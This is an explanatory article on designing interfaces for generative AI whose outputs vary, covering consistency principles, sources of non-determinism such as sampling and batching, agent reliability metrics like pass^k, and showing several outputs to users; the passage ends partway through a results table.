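# Designing interfaces for AI whose outputs vary, and keeping agents' actions open to human audit

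## What interface design assumed before generative AI

Interface design determines what people see on a screen, what they can do there and how the software responds. It draws on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. For decades, both fields dealt mostly with deterministic software, such as a calculator, which always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request, is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different outputs for the same user input. Companies now also use it to build agents, which make bookings, buy things or edit files while the user does something else. Much of the established advice on interfaces predates software that varies its outputs or carries out tasks unattended.

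### Language models, tokens, agents and tool calls

Most of these systems use a language model, a program that continues a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next. Software splits the text into units called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a hundred times or more for a paragraph. This choice usually involves chance, which is one reason outputs vary. The text a person types to start the process is called the prompt.

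A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, a folder of files or a payment service. To build one, developers connect a language model to the tools and describe them in the prompt. A tool call is a piece of the model's output, in an agreed format, that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the web page to open. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues with another call or a final answer. A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the final result. According to Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, the agent in most current systems takes a goal, makes a series of decisions and returns a result without the user present for any of it.

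### The same action, the same effect

The older assumption appears most clearly in the rule of consistency. In *Noddy's guide to consistency*, Monk (2000) described one form of the rule, action-effect consistency, in which an action should have the same effect whatever the context. For example, double-clicking a word should select the same stretch of text in a web form as in the browser's address bar. Monk argued that consistency makes software easier to learn, because someone who knows how a dialogue box behaves in Excel also knows how it behaves in Word. Software companies wrote the rule into style guides, beginning with Apple in 1987, and later built it into programming tools, so that developers had to make an extra effort to break it.

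A looser version is the fourth of the ten usability heuristics, which are rules of thumb for interfaces. According to Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a product should not leave people guessing whether two differently worded commands do the same job. Both versions concern knowledge that people carry from one place to another. Both also assume something more basic, that an action repeated in the *same* place will do the same thing again.

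Designers had good reasons to want controls to behave consistently. Consistency lets users turn repetition into skill. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while the fingers type "dw". They caution that practice has not made the editor simpler, and that the interface gets credit for work the user has done. Even so, the habit works only because "dw" deletes a word every time. Consistency also lets people predict what a control will do before they use it, and an undo command lets them easily reverse a mistake. It also makes faults easier to recognize. The software executive Saarinen (2026), in *How to Design for Human-agent Interaction*, describes the promise of product design as a button that does the same thing every time. If a button keeps that promise, any departure is a bug. When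 a generative system returns something different, the user can't tell from the difference alone whether anything went wrong.

Even before generative AI, the same input could produce different results in some interfaces. On a mobile phone from 2000, a number key entered a digit in one mode and a letter in another. Monk accepted such modes where a device had too few buttons, provided that the display showed which mode was on. He objected to hidden modes, such as a shift lock that people notice only after typing half a line of capitals. A designer can display a mode because it is a definite state, but nobody can show in the same way which of many possible texts a model is about to produce.

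In *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023) state that generative applications inherently violate the principle of consistent response. One request can yield many different outputs, several of them acceptable, a property they call generative variability. They consider it a core strength because it lets people explore a range of possibilities, but they warn that users who do not know about it will struggle.

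### Direct manipulation

Direct manipulation took consistency furthest. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1982. By his definition, the object of interest stays in view, and people act on it physically or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. Dragging a file into a folder is a familiar example.

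Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the appeal of direct manipulation with a scatter plot whose points fall into two clusters. The analyst draws a circle around one cluster, and the circled points become a new data set to analyze. They call this kind of interface a model world and contrast it with a conversation, where the user describes what should happen and the interface stands between the user and objects the user can't see. A chat with a language model is a conversation in this sense. They don't consider model worlds always better, because a script is best for a repetitive job and pointing is a poor way to refer to a whole class of objects at once.

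In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. They wondered which view users would come to prefer.

### Three gulfs between a person and a system

Hutchins and colleagues described two gaps that explain why some interfaces take so much effort to use, though later writers usually credit the idea to Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between a person's goal and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether the goal has been met. In their example of the second gulf, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current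 level, so the operator has to keep reading it and subtract mentally. A dial that shows the rate removes that work. The record of an agent's run can have the same defect as the gauge if it contains all the facts but leaves the reader to work out the answer to their question.

Language models most obviously change the first gulf. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, describes a shift from telling the computer how to do something to telling it what outcome is wanted, and adds that this reverses who holds control. But people don't necessarily know what to ask for. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that Norman's model of interaction includes a stage in which the user forms an intention, and that most research had taken this stage for granted. Someone who clicks "Bold" presumably wants bold type, but someone who types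 "Write a toast for Taylor" has hardly begun to decide what they want.

They named the resulting problem the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that accounts for what the model can do with it. It has three parts. The capability gap is not knowing what the task should consist of, such as which stories belong in a toast for a friend's retirement. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, when small changes in wording can alter the output considerably. The intentionality gap appears once the model has responded. People develop a sense of what a toast should be by writing it, so someone who receives a finished one has to judge it without that standard and may settle for the first version. A clearer display, the usual remedy for the gulf of evaluation, does not supply the missing standard.

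This is a theoretical account, drawn from cognitive science and an analysis of existing products. Sabouri and colleagues provide some evidence that the categories are useful. They watched eight people work through a restocking task with a spreadsheet agent that paused at each step, and sorted their difficulties under the three gulfs. Three participants had trouble turning their goals into instructions and left out important constraints. Five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how the correction would affect later steps. This second difficulty is a gulf of execution, which plain language should have closed. The sample was tiny, and the researchers used the three gulfs as preset categories, so the study illustrates the theory more than it tests it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all three gulfs and argues that narrowing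 the newest one requires both interfaces that help people say what they want and models that understand users better.

A request is underspecified when it leaves open choices that affect whether the result suits the user. With agents, those choices can include what the software may do. In Nielsen's example from *Intent by Discovery*, planning a trip to Chicago depends on the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether the AI may buy tickets or only prepare options.

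### Shneiderman and Maes, 1997

Long before language models, researchers disagreed about how much users should delegate to software. In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). The two disagreed less than the title suggests, but the points on which they did disagree are still debated.

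Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that has information about a user's preferences, acts without being asked, adapts as the user's interests change and keeps running while the user does other things. One of her group's agents, Letizia, followed the links on a web page ahead of its user to find topics the user had read about before. Another system, Kasbah, let people send agents to trade second-hand goods. A seller might set an asking price of $12 for a CD, a floor of $9 and a deadline of two months, and leave the haggling to the software. Maes argued that users needed agents to take on some of their load because the web was too large and unstructured to lay out on a screen, its users had little training, and people with too much to do have always delegated.

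To argue for predictability, Shneiderman pointed to cockpits and nuclear reactor control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off, even when it might have helped. He conceded "half a point", accepting that a system could adapt below the surface, as a computer does when it decides where on the disk to put a file, so long as users could still predict what would happen. Maes answered the worry about control by comparing an agent to a car mechanic. She does not know exactly how the mechanic will fix the car, and is glad not to, if the job comes out more or less right. She said users should be able to hand over tasks but must never *feel* out of control, and must understand what the agent does and where its limits are. Shneiderman liked her slide on this and said he might have written it himself.

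Shneiderman had called responsibility the central issue from the start. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents lets people hold the computer responsible, when the cause of a failure is always a programmer or an operator. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but did not see why the problem was special to agents. An accident at one of the debates suggests that assigning responsibility is harder than either acknowledged. Maes had proposed that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was taking photographs with it at the time, and nearly all came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for poor instructions; Wexelblat, as the user; and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave no proper feedback.

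Much of Maes's case for agents depended on using them where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Asked about medical systems and cockpits, she replied that she worked on low-risk applications because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Kasbah users risked a few dollars. An agent with access to a payment service or a company's files can do more harm, so Shneiderman's request that designers show users what is happening, so that they can supervise their agents, matters more for such agents than it did in 1997.

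### A class trip to the aquarium

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented case that combines these problems. A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults, giving the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the door, the class has to pay a surcharge because the agent had priced every child as a state resident and some were not. Nothing had prompted the teacher to think about residence.

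In the paper's terms, the price was task-valid, meaning correct for the request as the teacher stated it, but not user-valid, meaning right for this particular class. Execution was easy because one sentence replaced a whole booking form. The problem began with envisioning, because the teacher did not know that residence affected the price. Careful evaluation did not catch it, because the teacher checked the price against the website, which did list it. A conventional ticket page with separate boxes for residents and non-residents would have made the teacher choose between them.

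This story raises two design questions. The first is how to design for results that vary, since on another run the same request could lead the agent to price the children as non-residents, or to stop and ask. The second is how a person can learn what the agent did, including the choices it made on their behalf. Solving the first would not solve the second, because an agent that always gave the same answer would sell this teacher the wrong tickets every time. A complete record of the run that clearly showed the resident fare might have saved the teacher the surcharge, but it would not have made the next run more predictable.

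## Why outputs vary and how the variation is measured

The aquarium agent is non-deterministic, meaning that its output can change while the user's input stays the same. Computer scientists usually count everything a program receives as its input, including random numbers, the contents of a web page and, on a shared server, other people's requests. But users control only their own part of that input, so for interface design that is the part to hold constant.

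### Error, uncertainty and unpredictability

Non-determinism and error are separate properties, because two different answers can both be right and a system can give the same wrong answer every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task of one type fully right on all three attempts. Their failures recurred across attempts, so running such an agent again is unlikely to help.

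Uncertainty concerns how strongly the evidence, or the model's own probabilities, favour one answer. It differs from variation, since a program that always picks the most likely word will repeat its output even when the second most likely word is almost as likely. Unpredictability depends on what the observer can work out in advance.

Under this definition, whether an image generator is deterministic can depend on who chooses the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which the generator typically builds a picture. If the user supplies the seed with the prompt, the generator is deterministic, because it produces the same picture each time as long as the model and the machine stay the same. If the software picks a new seed for each request, the same generator is non-deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) makes the same point about language models. Their "random"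 draws come from a random-number generator that follows a fixed rule, so anyone who restores its starting state can reproduce the output, provided that the model, the text and the numerical environment also match.

A help page that stores one answer and shows it to everyone who asks the same question is deterministic while the stored copy lasts, even if a non-deterministic model wrote it. A system that treats "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently may still be deterministic, because they are different inputs even though they mean the same thing. Its fault is sensitivity to wording, which a user would hardly distinguish from non-determinism. A deterministic system can also be hard to predict. A chess program that searches to a fixed depth plays the same move in the same position every time, even if nobody watching could guess the move. A coin toss is non-deterministic and nobody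 can predict its result, but anyone can predict roughly how many heads will come up in a thousand tosses.

### Sampling and temperature

The most familiar source of variation is sampling, the use of chance to pick each token. The probabilities behind the pick start out as scores, which a formula called the softmax converts:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by $T$ doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The least likely token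 now comes up about once in 60 picks instead of once in 11.

Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long text. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, the software would pick it a hundred times in a row only about 37% of the time. Each less likely token also changes the text that the model continues from. In an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that receives the same message in three runs. It might ask a clarifying question in one, start by checking the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in the third.

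### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This removes chance from the choice, yet identical prompts often get different answers on shared services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why.

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so they round the results of calculations. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums.

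A server also groups requests into batches to use its chips fully. The batch size affects how the software splits each long sum among a chip's processing cores, so a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one and produce very slightly different scores. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then develops differently.

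Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same numbers every time, and that the operations a model uses to produce text do not normally depend on which core finishes first. This contradicts a common theory that outputs vary because whichever core finishes first adds its share first. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same answers. But users don't control what other people are asking at the same time, so for each user the service is non-deterministic.

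To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this variation was not an error. When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

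The fix slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Among later estimates, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models on servers, while *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% of a server's output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once. Only one needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic generation for debugging and verification. *LLM-42* and *CoRun* both propose scheduling methods that reduce the slowdown.

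Reusing saved computation is another numerical cause of variation, besides batch size. Servers often save the computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, though the model still generates each reply rather than returning a stored one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary, and found that this reuse could still change the answer. It also notes that SGLang's developers measured the overhead of their deterministic mode with this kind of reuse switched off, so their figure omits something real servers often do.

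### Model updates, wording and a changing environment

A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged product name, so that the same request gets a different answer, perhaps permanently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy does not reveal. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from running successive models five times on each task. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the share of tasks with unstable results rose from 22% to 38% on a set of professional tasks but fell on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Both releases were announced, whereas after an unannounced one a designer would know only that the product had started to behave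 differently.

Wording matters because people rarely type a request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each task in five ways, with the abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments that real users type. Accuracy fell slightly for some agents and sharply for others. This surprised the researchers because most of the same agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors. Rewording did more harm on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, than on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. The researchers attribute the difference to customer service agents having only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent on the open web to run an entirely different search.

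An agent's surroundings change as well. Web pages get new layouts, databases gain records and services fail to respond. Some of the resulting variation in output is what the user wants, since an agent asked for today's ticket price should give a new answer when the price goes up. But changes that are irrelevant to the task can also affect results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a desktop with cosmetic changes. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's stayed at about 36%.

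### Three kinds of consistency

Two runs of an agent can differ in several respects, because an agent takes actions as well as producing a result, and Rabanser and colleagues measure three of these.

Outcome consistency measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if only one fails. An airline agent that approves the same refund three times and refuses it twice scores 0.04. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reprint an older formula that Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected. It gave nearly the same score to one failure in five as to two.

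Trajectory consistency is whether an agent takes similar steps each time it does the same task. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order. An agent asked to add checks to a login form may edit the same files and run the same tests every time, but in a different order. The order matters if something interrupts the run. For example, an interruption between refunding a customer and confirming the return has different consequences depending on which the agent did first. Varying the order also makes the work harder to audit, because a reviewer cannot rely on finding the same steps in the same place.

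Resource consistency means that an agent uses about the same amount of time, money and computation each time it handles the same request. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a data analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times, with the temperature at 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all 15. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to do a task. The tests covered only two benchmarks, and several newer generations of models have come out since.

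### The chance of succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, this chance is $p^k$. An agent's pass^k is the average of this chance over tasks.

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs but have different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 0.8 chance on the rest, its pass^8 is 0.58, the average of 1 and 0.8⁸. The second agent is also easier to use well, because people can learn which tasks to leave to it and which to check, whereas the first might fail on any task.

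Researchers don't know $p$, so they estimate pass^k from $n$ runs of each task, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass^k formula gives rough estimates when there are few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from 8 successes in 10 runs and presents it as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But an agent whose true success rate was 80% would have a 17% chance. The formula is right on average over many batches of ten runs, but for one task in one batch it can return only 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the 2.2% should not be read as a forecast.

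The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of $k$ runs succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions an agent can produce, but not consistently. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works, while someone who sends an agent to make a single booking needs pass^k.

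### What repeated runs have found

Several studies from 2026 let readers compare the tasks an agent solved at least once with those it solved every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) used operations research problems, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) used tasks on websites, and *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a set of coding tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer work.

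| Study | Agent and tasks | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 operations research tasks | 3 | 44% | 13% |
| *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* | Web agent without memory, WebArena | 3 | 65% | 43% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 professional tasks | 5 | 28% | 14% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1, 32 coding test cases | 5 | 97% | 47% |
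| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 with Agent S3, OSWorld | 10 | 78% | 36% |

The rows can't be used to rank the agents, because the tasks differ and extra runs give an agent more chances both to succeed once and to fail once. Still, the gap is wide in every row. Newer agents fail less often on OSWorld. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks and got an average score of 90.8%, counting partial credit. An average that high leaves less room for results to vary, but it doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time.

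Even recent models' outputs still vary a lot on harder tasks. Sediqin and colleagues checked 180 successes by five agents on Terminal-Bench against repeated runs of the same tasks. In 68 cases, the agent failed at least once. For Claude Fable 5.1, this happened in 21 of 43 cases. The runs came from a public leaderboard, so the researchers did not control the settings.

An overall score can hide variation on individual tasks. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1's quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the total. A company that looked only at the total would think the agent very steady and miss the inconsistency that users with those 16 tasks would see.

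Measurements of how much an agent's results vary can change when repeated. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks and found that results varied on 25% of them. When they repeated 50 of those tasks, chosen at random within categories, with the same settings, results varied on 46%. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but too few to measure precisely how inconsistent it is.

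### Randomness, ambiguous instructions and changing plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated what makes computer-use agents inconsistent by removing one suspected cause at a time. They measured the share of OSWorld tasks that an agent completed in all three runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 and using batch-invariant arithmetic removed the models' own randomness, but this was possible with only three small open models. OpenCUA's score rose from 12.5% to 18% and UI-TARS-1.5's from 15% to 20.5%, while a small Qwen model's fell from 22% to 17%. For all three, the number of tasks the model completed in all of its runs was still lower than the number it completed in an average run. The remaining differences between runs presumably came from the desktop, where a window might open a moment later than before.

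Clearer instructions helped more reliably. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what would count as success, GPT-5 went from 45% to 58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 67% and Kimi 2.5 from 36% to 38%. An agent given an underspecified request can fill in the missing details differently each time, and only some of the results will suit the user. These gains overstate what ordinary users could achieve, because the researchers took the missing details from the scripts that graded the tasks. The gains also partly reflect higher average success rates, not just greater consistency.

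In a further test, a simulated user told the agent what had gone wrong after a failed attempt and let it retry up to five times. Kimi reached 63%, compared with 50% when told only that it had failed. The figures were 63% and 56% for GPT-5, and 71% and 67% for Claude. Much of the benefit came from the explanation, not just the extra attempts.

The researchers also gave agents a plan drawn from their earlier runs, so that they would not start from scratch each time. A fixed plan like this helps only if it is good. After two rounds, GPT-5 improved from 58% to 65% and Kimi from 38% to 42%, while Claude fell from 67% to 66%.

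The study does not report what share of the inconsistency each cause explains. It tested randomness on small models and the other two causes on large ones, so the effect sizes are not comparable. Its results do suggest that setting the temperature to 0 is not enough to make an agent dependable.

### What a designer can remove

Designers can remove more of the variation when their company runs the model on its own servers. The company can fix the seed or set the temperature to 0, use batch-invariant arithmetic, and keep the same model file for years. Customers of a commercial service have less control, because some reasoning models accept no temperature setting and customers can't use a seed to control how the provider batches requests or when it changes the model.

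Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the rest of what the model receives, such as retrieved documents, stored memories and the list of tools, and replaying recorded tool results instead of using live ones. This works for testing, and anyone hoping to reproduce a past run as evidence would need the same materials. It doesn't work for an agent buying tickets, because the agent needs the current price. People's wording will also vary as long as they can type freely. A form with fixed fields would remove most of that variation, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a language model.

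Variation is sometimes useful. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding agent in an automated pipeline, where the same input should give the same output, with a brainstorming tool that would be useless if it offered the same ideas every time. Even when people want a single correct answer, variation helps because asking again may correct a mistake. A deterministic system would repeat the mistake if asked in the same words.

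## Showing several outputs and showing doubt

If asking again can correct a mistake, an interface can save the user from having to ask again by showing several outputs at once. Someone collecting ideas can then pick a favourite, and someone who needs a fact can see whether the outputs agree. An interface can also show a single output and mark the parts that may be wrong.

### From seven principles to six

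Researchers at IBM developed the idea that variation is useful because it lets people explore. In 2023, Weisz and colleagues described a generative system as opening up a "space" of possible results. An artist might want to see a picture in several styles, and a programmer might want many different test cases for the same code. Weisz and colleagues drew on published research to propose seven principles for designing under "generative variability", where a system's outputs vary. Six are to design for multiple outputs, imperfection, exploration, human control, explanations, and mental models (users' own ideas of how a system works). The seventh is to guard against harm.

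*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) makes variability a separate principle, one of six. The other five cover responsible design, mental models, appropriate trust and reliance, co-creation, and imperfection. An earlier version of the list had grown to eight after feedback from a workshop and from IBM's own designers. Then 18 design practitioners looked for examples of the principles in nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. After this exercise, the researchers reclassified exploration from a principle to one of two goals a user might have. The other goal is optimization, which means getting one output that meets particular criteria. The practitioners rated how clear and relevant the principles were, so the exercise doesn't show whether products that follow them serve people better.

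The principle on variability comes with four techniques. The first is to generate several outputs per request. The software can then show all of them or only the best. The image generator DreamStudio produced four pictures by default and up to ten on demand. The second technique is to keep a history of outputs with their prompts and settings, because users may be unable to produce the same result twice. The third is to provide tools for sorting and labelling outputs, so that users can keep track of the ones they like. The fourth is to mark how the outputs differ, which matters most when they look alike. Image generators usually lay pictures out in a grid, but one prototype for translating program code highlighted the places where its translations differed.

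Controls for the number of outputs and the random seed come under co-creation instead. The 2023 paper also suggested letting people raise the temperature while looking for ideas and lower it once they settle on a direction.

### Getting outputs that differ in the right way

Exploring several outputs is worthwhile only if they differ in ways the user cares about. According to *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), earlier studies of generated text and code found persistent limits on diversity, even when each output was suitable on its own. The benchmark tests for the same problem in interface design by giving models open-ended briefs, such as a dashboard for tracking a queue of patients. It scores originality separately from how many requirements a design meets, because ten dashboards could all satisfy the brief and still look much the same.

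Asking for variety in a text prompt can also go wrong. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) tested a tool that lets people specify how a set of images should vary and check whether it does. With only a prompt box, some participants who wanted one doctor per picture, varied across the set, got a crowd of diverse doctors in each picture. Some gave up early. More images or a new seed would not have helped, because neither lets the user specify how the pictures should differ.

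*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which draws on 51 systems, describes such controls by what the user sees, the part of the model that the control changes, and the rule connecting the two. Labelling a slider "variety" settles only what the user sees, so the designer still has to decide which part of the model the slider changes and how.

### Choosing an output and checking an answer

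Someone choosing a logo wants the outputs to differ and can pick one by taste. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together hopes the outputs will agree, and can't use taste to decide which is right if they don't. Weisz and colleagues suggested that differences between outputs could provide inspiration, and that the parts of a code translation that stay the same across several attempts are more likely to be correct. A grid of pictures works for choosing a logo, but for the medicine question the interface has to highlight the specific claims on which the answers conflict.

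Agreement among a model's answers counts as evidence because a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the model's mistakes scatter, the right answer will come up most often. A method called self-consistency relies on this by generating several answers and returning the most common. If a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. But if the model answers it wrong 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Extra samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, whether or not that answer is true. Majority voting can therefore make accuracy worse on hard questions, an effect that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes from earlier research.

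When an interface shows several outputs, the majority answer can still be wrong. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked a logic puzzle about three people from different families. Keira is an oldest child with a brother, Clarissa is a youngest child with a brother, and Olive is a youngest child with a sister. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, since Keira's brother must be younger than she is. Yet in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira. Anyone who read the explanations might have noticed that two of those eight went on to state that Clarissa has an elder brother.

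Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models are consistently wrong. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had models answer each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, though weakly. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

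GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the error rate on such hard questions won't carry over to everyday ones. But an exploratory check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. Consulting a second company's model may be only a partial remedy, because in the same check GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain.

Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), the models MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer to clinical questions 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of the medical concepts they cited. Different reasons can both be sound, but a doctor would probably want to know that they differ, and a display that counted only matching answers would hide this.

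### How people respond to several answers

Swoopes and colleagues tested whether seeing the variation would make people trust a model less and see it as less human. Each of their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one of four questions, ranging from the puzzle about Keira to advice on work-life balance. They saw GPT-4's response in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. The form had no significant effect on their questionnaire responses about trust, workload or how human the system seemed.

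In interviews, though, participants said they checked the answers against one another. One who saw conflicting solutions to the puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who kept getting the same main answer about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said "I wouldn't even check Google". One participant took differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge.

These opposite reactions may help explain why the study found no overall effect. If agreement raised trust on some questions and disagreement lowered it on others, the average could stay about the same. The study had four or five people per question, which was too few to tell. It also measured how much people said they trusted the system, not how often they accepted a wrong answer.

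*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) found a much clearer effect among 15 blind and low-vision people, who could not check the descriptions by looking at the images. For each image, participants had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable. They worked with one description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a version that merged the nine and summarized where the descriptions agreed and disagreed.

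| What participants received | Unreliable claims identified per image | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 2.62 | 3.93 |

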